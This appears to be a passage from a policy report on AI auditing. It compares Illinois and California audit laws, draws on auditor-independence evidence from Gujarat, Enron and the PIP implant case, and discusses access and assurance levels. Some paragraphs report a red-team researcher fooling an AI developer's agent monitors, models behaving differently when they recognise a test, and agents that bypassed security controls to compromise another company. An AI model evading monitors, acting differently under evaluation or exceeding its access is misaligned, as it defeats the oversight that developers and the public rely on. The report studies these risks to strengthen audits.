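| One test before each release | Ran the poor test four times | Substantial compliance | None |
| One test before each release, with refusals removed | Ran the poor test four times | The deviation, if she considers it material | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
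| One test before each release | Ran a good test three times and skipped the fourth | The missing test, if she considers it material | Up to $1 million for a first violation |

The developer that promised to remove the refusals is worse off than the one that made the looser promise, although both ran the same test. The developer that skipped one of its four tests might still receive a finding of substantial compliance. That finding would not protect it from the attorney general, because the act penalises any failure to comply with the framework.

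A developer could also justify redacting this part of the report on public safety grounds more easily than most others, because details of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. Even if the auditor had explained exactly why the questions were poor, the attorney general might see only a note that the developer had removed a passage on test design. An employee could supply the missing information. The act protects safety staff who go to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

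An unfavourable audit carries no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would have to prove a violation in court. A company can also be penalised for failing to publish the report or for making misleading statements. The $1 million limit for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company the act covers. The act doesn't explain how to count violations. If each of the four poor tests broke a promise and counted separately, the total could reach $10 million, with up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other three.

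### Swapping the state audit for a federal one

The act allows Illinois to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own requirements if the document calls for equivalent or stricter outside audits. A developer can then comply by declaring that it will follow the federal text and doing so, but if it fails to follow that text, it violates the Illinois act. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that opted in. The federal audit would have to cover the reporting of safety incidents, which the Illinois audit leaves out. Congress has not yet passed such a law.

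### How California will designate verification organisations

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to California creating a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The enacted text sets no date for the first designation, although the article on the State Senate's site gives 1 January 2028 as the date by which the state must certify IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept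 payment from those companies at "reasonable market rates".

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must account for conflicts of interest, false statements, cybersecurity lapses and "failures to adhere to appropriate standards". The law does not specify which standards are appropriate. Because each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, two IVOs could assess the same model differently and both keep their designations.

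Every year an IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding. It doesn't have to report what it found about any model, so legislators won't learn from these reports whether the models it assessed were safe. In a lawsuit, an audit under the framework is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

### From a standards commission to working groups

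California's SB 813, as rewritten in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations" to certify AI models. These organisations would have withdrawn the certificate from any model that no longer met their requirements. A certificate would have given the developer some protection in lawsuits.

By January 2026 the bill no longer included the certificates or the legal protection. The Senate floor analysis of that month's version lists an organisation called Fathom as the bill's source. This version would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission to designate the IVOs.

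According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a later version would have had the commission write two tiers of standards. Minimum compliance standards would have covered whether a system met California's legal requirements. Advanced safety standards would have identified systems that went substantially beyond those requirements and reflected emerging best practice. IVOs would have been the auditors qualified to judge systems against the advanced tier.

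The commission would have had seven members: two from AI businesses of different sizes, an academic, an accountant, representatives of civil society and of workers, and the attorney general or a delegate. It would have had to set "objective and clearly defined criteria" for matters such as whether a developer's safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate for the system's purpose. The Illinois act lacks such criteria, so an auditor there deciding whether a bioweapons test was good enough could have used California's standards as evidence of best practice.

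Under the enacted law, the agency will identify standards that other bodies have published and consider them when it writes its criteria for IVOs. It must also convene advisory working groups to gather outside views, including those of AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature. The law has no commission and neither tier of standards, and it does not assign anyone to write a standard for judging a model.

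Drafters also changed two definitions late in the process. In the previous version, a "covered AI audit" assessed whether an AI system met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements in state law. In the final version, it assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply. The auditor now judges how the company works more than how the model performs, so the audit is closer to an ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The previous version also made independence part of the definition of an IVO, which excluded any body that depended financially on a developer. Independence is now one of the criteria that the agency must consider.

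Repeated redrafting has left the law inconsistent. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but its closing clauses allow an IVO to register without auditing compliance with state law. The agency will have to decide whether an organisation that only tests models can qualify.

### The auditor registry

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Covered audits would include those of a developer's compliance with SB 53, the Californian law that already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A laboratory that tests a model's knowledge of biology probably wouldn't need to register, because it isn't checking controls that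 a law requires. An auditor who checked only compliance with the Illinois act probably wouldn't either, even at a developer in San Francisco, since registrants are asked which Californian laws they work under.

To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any certifications it holds, the standards it applies and the basis for its claims about the reliability of its methods. The agency publishes this information and issues a number, which the auditor must display in its advertising. The law requires audit teams to have the necessary skills. But unlike an accreditation body, the agency doesn't have to test those skills before it registers a firm, so registration is not evidence of competence.

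California's conduct rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. A firm may not audit controls it helped design. It may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company within the past 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final law dropped that ban, so an auditor could join the company soon after finishing the work. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

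Under the California framework, the audit report must include the results, suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and describe whether the company followed its own safety protocols, where these fall within the audit's scope. The auditor must also list anything within the scope that she did not assess and any material gaps in her evidence or access. Illinois requires a description of the audit's methods but does not require this list. However, the California report goes only to the company, which doesn't have to publish it.

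California's AB 1405 is hard to enforce because it relies on complaints. The agency may investigate when someone reports a violation, and it can then remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. New York City also relied on complaints and received two in two years. In California, the auditor's own employees are best placed to complain, and the law protects them from retaliation. A client that has paid for a lenient audit has little reason to report it, and outsiders may never see it. AB 1405 sets no fine for an unregistered firm that sells audits anyway, so the state would have to rely on other laws.

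### The same test in California

California would not require the developer with the poor bioweapons test to have any audit. If the developer hired a registered auditor in 2029 to check its compliance with SB 53, the auditor would probably reach the same conclusion as the Illinois auditor, because SB 53 also lets the developer write its own framework. But if the audit's scope included the quality of the test and the auditor had not examined it, the auditor would have to say so.

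An IVO could go further than the Illinois auditor by asking the developer for a version of the model without the refusals, repeating the test and concluding that the model gives dangerous help. California will designate these organisations for their expertise in assessing risk, and each will have proposed metrics for doing so. The Californian assessment might therefore find a danger that the compulsory Illinois audit had missed. But it is voluntary, and a developer that suspects its own tests are poor has the least reason to commission one.

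The two systems could eventually support each other. Illinois auditors must demonstrate competence, and designation as an IVO would be good evidence of it. But California's deadline for writing the criteria falls on the same day the Illinois duty begins, so developers will probably have to choose their first auditors without that evidence.

### Plans for licences and embedded evaluators

Virginia is studying whether to license IVOs. A licence could be a stronger tool than California's designation if the state also barred unlicensed organisations from doing the work.

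AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would take California well beyond its September laws by placing state-assigned evaluators inside the largest AI developers. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) argues that the public knows about recent incidents mainly because companies chose to disclose them. It gives the Hugging Face attack as an example, since it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report it. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes hundreds of agents that coordinated, bypassed security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure. The Illinois act may have a similar gap, because it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although its definition also covers some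 cases in which a model deceives its developer.

AB 1 would require developers to report more incidents and to do so within 24 hours. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident.

The bill would apply its strictest duties to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. That test would cover a laboratory with large models and few sales, which the Illinois revenue test does not. According to *RTFB*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), the bill would also lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems. A draft federal law could block parts of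 the bill.

An evaluator working inside the company could have seen the fifty questions while staff were still writing them and objected before the first release, whereas an Illinois auditor might read about them months after the public had begun using the model. Developers select their own auditors under both the Illinois act and California's September laws, and AB 1 would also take that choice away from them.

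## Who picks and pays the auditor

The Illinois developer with the badly run bioweapons test would choose its own auditor, agree the fee, and decide whether to hire the same firm again the next year. Employers in New York City, companies seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the largest online platforms in Europe can also choose their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no third-party audit market in which the audited company did not hire the auditor directly.

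### Why the arrangement may bias reports

The argument against this arrangement has three premises:

1. The audited company chooses and pays the auditor.
2. The auditor wants repeat business from this company and others like it.
3. Outsiders rarely discover that a report was too lenient.

If all three hold, an auditor does better by favoring her clients. Audits can become lenient without anyone being corrupt. If companies drop strict auditors and keep lenient ones, the lenient ones end up with most of the work, even if they sincerely believe their own reports.

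Credit ratings offer some evidence for the second premise. Some rating agencies charge the company whose debt they rate, while others charge investors. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of one agency of each kind, which found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

AI auditors can depend on a developer for access as well as fees. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside assessors need a developer's cooperation to get access to its future models, so they may soften their conclusions or avoid disclosures that would annoy it. A nonprofit that takes no money from developers still faces this pressure. Several of the paper's co-authors work for such assessors and know the problem first-hand.

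The third premise is weaker where the test is exact and the figures are public, as in a New York bias audit, where anyone can spot an impossible ratio. But an employer who sees a vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't tell whether the auditor was thorough.

### A small calculation

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer has broken its own safety framework. She expects to earn $4 million in future fees from this client, and an honest report carries a 50% chance of losing them, so her expected loss is 0.5 × $4 million = $2 million. A false clean report carries a 10% chance of being discovered and bringing a $10 million penalty, so its expected loss is 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million. She would therefore expect to lose less money by filing the false report.

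In general, honesty pays only if

*d* × *P* > *l* × *F*

where *d* is the chance of detection, *P* the penalty, *l* the chance that an honest report loses the client, and *F* the future income from that client. Changing any of the four can reverse the auditor's choice.

| Situation | Cost of an honest bad report | Cost of a false good report | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses, detection 0.1 | $2 million | $1 million | False |
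| Company chooses, detection 0.3 | $2 million | $3 million | Honest |
| Random assignment, detection 0.1 | $0 | $1 million | Honest |
| Company chooses and also buys $6 million of consulting, detection 0.3 | $5 million | $3 million | False |

Random assignment works here because the auditor's report no longer affects whether she gets more work. In the last row, the client is worth $10 million to her, so the probability of detection would have to exceed 0.5 to keep her honest, which is higher than an ordinary auditor would require.

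Assignment alone has two weaknesses. The company could still secretly bribe the auditor, and lying would be worthwhile for her if the bribe exceeded $1 million at a detection rate of 0.1, or $3 million at a rate of 0.3. The auditor might also skip the work. If proper testing costs her $1.5 million and an invented report costs nothing, she saves money by inventing one when the expected penalty is $1 million, but not when it is $3 million. Assignment therefore works best if somebody also checks the auditors.

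### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, its High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The audits were therefore already mandatory. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for an inaccurate report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when the work at a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

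Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. By random draw, 233 of them joined the new arrangement for two years, 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring auditors as before. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
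- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

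To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73 per cent were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The back-checks found 59 per cent of plants over the limit and only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

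The new arrangement cut false readings of this kind by about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so better auditors do not explain the change. This is also evidence against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to earlier research on accountants, that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial. Some false reporting remained. Under the new system, auditors put 39 per cent of plants just inside the limit for particles, against 14 per cent in the back-checks.

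Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, puts the fall at 28 per cent. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group make the estimate larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

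The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is because honest reports changed behaviour where a plant expected the regulator to act on them, and the regulator was much harsher on extreme violations. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with under 10 per cent when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

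The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which hints that the pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant can pick a lenient one. They estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

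Gujarat later adopted much of the scheme. 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors can influence the match, and the plant pays a fixed fee. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that assign environmental auditors to projects at random, although another clause still refers to audits that a project's owner assigns. These reforms show that governments can run such a system at scale, but not that the improvement in honesty has lasted.

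How well the result applies to AI depends on what the auditor judges. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant. Similarly, a second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from the same records, or repeat a test on a saved copy of a model. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether a developer's internal controls are adequate. If a regulator docked the first auditor's pay for disagreeing with the second, the first would have a reason to guess what the second would write.

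### Enron and the reform of financial auditing

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using outside partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, so losing Enron as a client would have cost the firm more than twice the audit fee. In early 2001 Andersen took one of its accounting experts off Enron matters after Enron complained about his objections.

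These fees were less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had little reason to risk its reputation for one client. But the partner in charge of the Enron account had much more to lose than the firm did if Enron left. For a large firm, *F* should therefore include what the client is worth to the person who signs the report.

Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had already lost its audit business.

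Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that registers auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The act also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required the lead partner on an audit to step aside after five years, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the company's board. Three former heads of the American securities regulator wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

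Duflo and colleagues did not count Sarbanes-Oxley as a fundamental change in auditors' incentives because the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor. The law raised the chance of detection and reduced the income at stake, but left the client free to dismiss an auditor.

Research supports the inspections more than the ban on other services. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not, because some foreign governments refused to admit its inspectors. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no sign that auditors who earned more from other services were less likely to warn that a client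 might go out of business. Neither study was a randomised experiment, and countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that refuse.

### The breast implant case

In Europe, the manufacturer of a risky medical device hires a notified body to assess it. Some sellers of biometric AI will have to do the same. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. For years PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French authorities discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had fitted the implants in many thousands of women.

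TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, gives its account in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). It says PIP showed its auditors extensive paperwork about the approved gel and hid everything about the unapproved material. It stresses that its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants. French criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud.

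A different inspection might have caught PIP. In 2021 a French appeal court said TÜV should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" between the amount of approved gel PIP bought and the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). For example, a company that buys enough gel for 1,000 implants but sells 5,000 must be getting the rest of its filling elsewhere. An auditor could see this from the purchase and production records alone.

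The European Court of Justice (2017) held that a certifier, or "notified body", had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records. In May 2023 France's highest court set aside, in whole or in part, the 2021 ruling and the rulings of two other appeal courts, and sent the case back to be heard again. In 2024 the French court took a stricter line, holding that the certifier could be liable for not making unannounced inspections, or inspections that the facts called for, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

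PIP is weaker evidence of bias than Gujarat, since nobody has shown that TÜV went easy on PIP to keep its business. It is better evidence for the third premise. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and what they would read, so the chance of detection was low. A certifier that chose to add surprise visits would also have been less attractive to manufacturers, who could choose a rival that did only the minimum. The EU's later law on medical devices removes that disadvantage by requiring every notified body to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years, but manufacturers still choose which body to hire.

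An AI developer could similarly deceive an auditor by showing her records of careful tests on one version of a model while releasing another. The auditor's equivalent of counting the gel would be to compare the saved copy that the developer tested with the one that customers use.

### When reputation keeps auditors honest

The usual reply is that auditors have a commercial reason to be honest, because nobody would buy an audit from one known for leniency. In the calculation, a damaged reputation works like a larger penalty. Suppose exposure would also cost the auditor $15 million in business from other clients. A false report then has an expected cost of 0.1 × (10 + 15) = $2.5 million, which is more than the $2 million cost of honesty. But the auditor loses this business only if somebody detects the false report. If the chance of detection were 0.05, the expected cost would fall to $1.25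 million, and lying would again be cheaper than honesty.

The Gujarat data allow a direct test of this reply. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had chosen for themselves. Fifteen of the 17 reported less pollution, on average, than the back-checks found, but some were close to the truth. A firm in the top quarter for accuracy was paid about 12 per cent more per audit than one in the bottom quarter, and its clients received about 22 per cent fewer costly sanctions. With only 17 firms, the difference in pay could be due to chance.

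According to the researchers, cleaner plants pay extra for a trusted auditor because the regulator then leaves them alone, while dirtier plants buy cheap, lenient reports. The head of the regulator said it knew which auditors were good and which were bad. Reputation can therefore keep a few honest firms in business in a mostly dishonest market, but the clients with the most to hide don't hire them.

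Letting companies choose and pay their own auditors may be good enough for a voluntary standard. A vendor with a well-run programme can pay for a respected certifier, and buyers who know which certifiers deserve respect can treat other vendors with suspicion. A legal mandate is also meant to reach the worst companies, which can satisfy it with the most lenient auditor the law allows. A mandate can enlarge the market for weak audits by creating customers who want only a document. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad audit requirements could encourage auditors to "churn out" poor work.

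Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even very concentrated audit markets need oversight. Reputation should work better when there are only a few auditors, since each has more to lose and readers can follow their records, but it didn't prevent the audit failures at Andersen, one of only five giant firms.

### Remedies for AI audits

Lawmakers and standards bodies have several ways to make auditors less dependent on their clients. Each works on a different part of the calculation.

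| Remedy | What it changes | Existing rules for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial ties and result-based pay | Reduces the income at stake | Illinois, California and European platform audits restrict both; New York City bans financial ties |
| Limits on moving between auditor and client | Reduces the value of a future job | California, for audit staff who recently worked at the company |
| Pooled or public funding | Takes the fee out of the client's hands | None of the audit laws described so far |
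| Assignment by a regulator | Stops the client from dropping a strict auditor | Proposed in California's AB 1 |
| Inspection of auditors | Raises the chance of detection | Accreditation of ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers; European supervision of notified bodies |
| Professional certification | Gives the auditor a licence to lose | Partial: California will register auditors and designate some as qualified |

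Bans on financial ties between auditor and client are the most common remedy and the easiest to write. They stop an auditor from owning shares in the client, and sometimes from selling it advice, but the client still pays the audit fee. A ban on result-based pay leaves a similar gap, because a company can reward clean reports the following year by rehiring only the auditors who gave them.

An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it, whatever her employer earns. Limits on moving between the two jobs are meant to reduce that incentive. The April 2025 version of California's registry bill would have required a 12-month gap before moving in either direction, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), but the final law kept the gap only for people moving from the company to its auditor. However, Brundage and colleagues estimate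 that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and a long ban on joining developers might deter some experts from auditing.

Requiring companies to change auditors after a few years is probably not enough. Gujarat had this rule before the experiment, but each plant still chose its next auditor, so audit firms gained from being known as lenient.

Brundage and colleagues list insurers, customers in high-risk industries, a pool run by a regulator, and an industry levy as possible sources of funding for audits. They recommend more research instead of choosing one, because little evidence exists beyond a few studies. Insurers are promising payers because they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about losses its policy covers, and a rejected job applicant who never sues costs it nothing. A pool would avoid this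 problem, but by itself it would still let the audited company choose the most lenient auditor.

Assigning auditors is central to the argument, and the Gujarat experiment tested it, though only in combination with other changes. Assignment would be harder to arrange for frontier AI. In Gujarat, between 34 and 42 audit firms worked each year, all taking the same kinds of samples. Few organisations assess frontier models, and they specialise. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on whether models deceive people, and SecureBio on biological risks, so a random draw could send the wrong specialist. The state could instead draw separately for each subject, or assign a group of firms that covers them all. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in such cases. A fixed term of three years would keep the benefit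 of assignment, as long as the developer couldn't end it early.

A regulator that picks auditors by hand could send the harshest one to a company that had criticised the government. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to government ones partly because spreading authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. Assigning auditors at random, as Gujarat's software does, also protects against this. AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators, so the risk would depend on how the state chose them.

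Certifying auditors is a weak safeguard unless someone checks their work. The auditors in Gujarat held certificates and could lose them, but 29 per cent of their readings at ordinary plants were false because almost nobody checked. California's registry has a similar weakness because it relies on complaints. As written, India's new national rules go further, with an examination, a public register, and an agency that monitors auditors' performance.

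Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the American accounting board. The Business Software Alliance objects to the broader idea of compulsory AI audits. According to the Senate committee's summary, it argues that the field still lacks full standards, rules of conduct and enough resources. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) responds that New York City's law has already led to the creation of many audit firms. This is a fair point about the number of auditors, but many of those firms' audits contained basic errors.

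Inspection may be the most practical place to start, because it needs fewer auditors than assignment and leaves existing contracts in place. An inspector could take a random fifth of the year's audits, as in Gujarat, and repeat the parts with an exact answer, such as an impact ratio or a test score on a saved model. For the rest, the inspector could read the auditor's working papers and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In Illinois, where the act covers only a handful of developers, the state could inspect every audit.

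## What the auditor may see: access, evidence and levels of assurance

An honest auditor can still miss a serious fault if she sees too little. The hypothetical developer with the badly run bioweapons test could truthfully report that its model refused 48 of 50 dangerous questions. An auditor who reads only that report can't discover that the model knows the answers, no matter who hired her. How much confidence her conclusion deserves depends on what the developer lets her examine.

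### Four grades of access

An auditor who sees only the developer's published documents can check whether they agree with one another. She might notice that the developer promises in its safety framework to measure what the model can do, while its published result counts only refusals. She can't tell from the documents whether the staff ran the test at all.

Query access, often called "black-box" access, lets her send the model prompts and read its answers, as a customer does. She can repeat the fifty questions, confirm the refusals, and then try rewording them. If a rewording works, she has proved that the safeguard can fail. If none works, she has proved much less. Suppose she sends 1,000 prompts, drawn at random from those that ill-intentioned users might try, and the model refuses them all. If a share *p* of such prompts would succeed, the chance of seeing no success is

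(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

This falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 0.003. She can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than three prompts in a thousand would get through, but if users make a million attempts a year, almost 3,000 could still succeed. Real attackers also get through more often than random attempts would, because they build on whatever nearly worked.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers. With a copy of them, the auditor can retrain the model to stop refusing and ask the fifty questions again. If it then answers 40 correctly, the developer's finding of low risk was wrong, and anyone who stole the weights could retrain the model the same way. If the auditor can also search the training data, she might find the fifty questions among the examples that taught the model to refuse, which would mean the developer tested it on questions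 it had already seen.

An auditor who has the weights and data also needs internal records and conversations with staff to find out what the developer knew and how it uses the model. She might learn that a company biologist ran a better test in the spring, got 38 correct answers out of 50, and saw a manager leave the result out of the risk report. She might also learn that engineers have been using a stronger, unreleased model for months. Interviews matter because an auditor can't request a document she doesn't know exists. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

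An auditor can have one kind of access without the others. An Illinois auditor might read the company's records without having access to the model, and an outside laboratory might have the model's weights but never meet the staff. Even an auditor with all of these kinds of access could miss a decision that two managers made by phone.

### Why queries are not enough

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the first full case against relying on queries. They argue that "white-box" access to a model's inner workings allows stronger attacks, closer study of how the model reaches its answers, and retraining. They also ask for "outside-the-box" access to materials such as code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results, which helps an auditor decide what to test.

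Since then the debate has shifted from how deeply auditors can examine a model to when they can examine it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) notes that outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for some time. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so good behaviour during an audit may not carry over to ordinary use.

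An outside researcher's work at Anthropic shows what deeper access can reveal. In its progress report for June 2026, METR (2026) describes how the researcher spent weeks at the company testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. A customer sending queries could not have run this test, because the monitors are internal to the company.

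Private documents can also change the meaning of public ones. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report added that the company might plausibly have passed that factor overall, although it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was about it.

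### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor saw and how much she took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

| Level | Evidence | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company supplies much of it | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
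| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in its models | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Broader evidence and fewer assumptions | The same kinds of risk, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to expose deliberate deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

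At AAL-1, the auditor in the example might report that the model answers 40 of the 50 questions once she has removed its refusals. She would be assuming that the developer gave her the same model that customers use. At AAL-2, she could check that assumption against release records, ask staff about it, and find the biologist's test from the spring. At AAL-4, she would have to rule out that the developer had trained and hidden a more dangerous model, which might mean accounting for the work done on all of the developer's chips. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund research into the methods that the top two levels would need.

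The scale would make it harder for a company to present a shallow audit as a thorough one, but it doesn't measure how safe the company is. A developer could receive a favourable report at AAL-1 and a damning one at AAL-2, and the damning report would be more reliable.

Since January, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The access included the models' raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR used this and other information to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. The breadth of access looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, though METR still depended on what each company chose to provide.

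### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because, they argue, risk comes from a combination of digital systems, computing hardware and the way people govern them. An auditor who studies only one part can make what they call an abstraction error by judging the overall risk from that part alone. The released model in the example might pass every test while the stronger internal one ran with weaker safeguards. A thief might also copy the weights from a badly protected server, a risk that testing the model's answers would not reveal.

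The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. This is much wider than the Illinois audit, which concentrates on catastrophic risk. Auditors would also judge matters such as a company's safety culture, for which there are no agreed criteria.

In its technical report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum describes a narrower role for outsiders. The Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, says that outside assessments add to the developer's own safety work, for instance by confirming a result or supplying expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI describes its earlier testing programme in similar terms. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test, for example, whether the model could plan laboratory work or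 carry out cyberattacks, and their results supplemented the evaluations under OpenAI's own safety framework.

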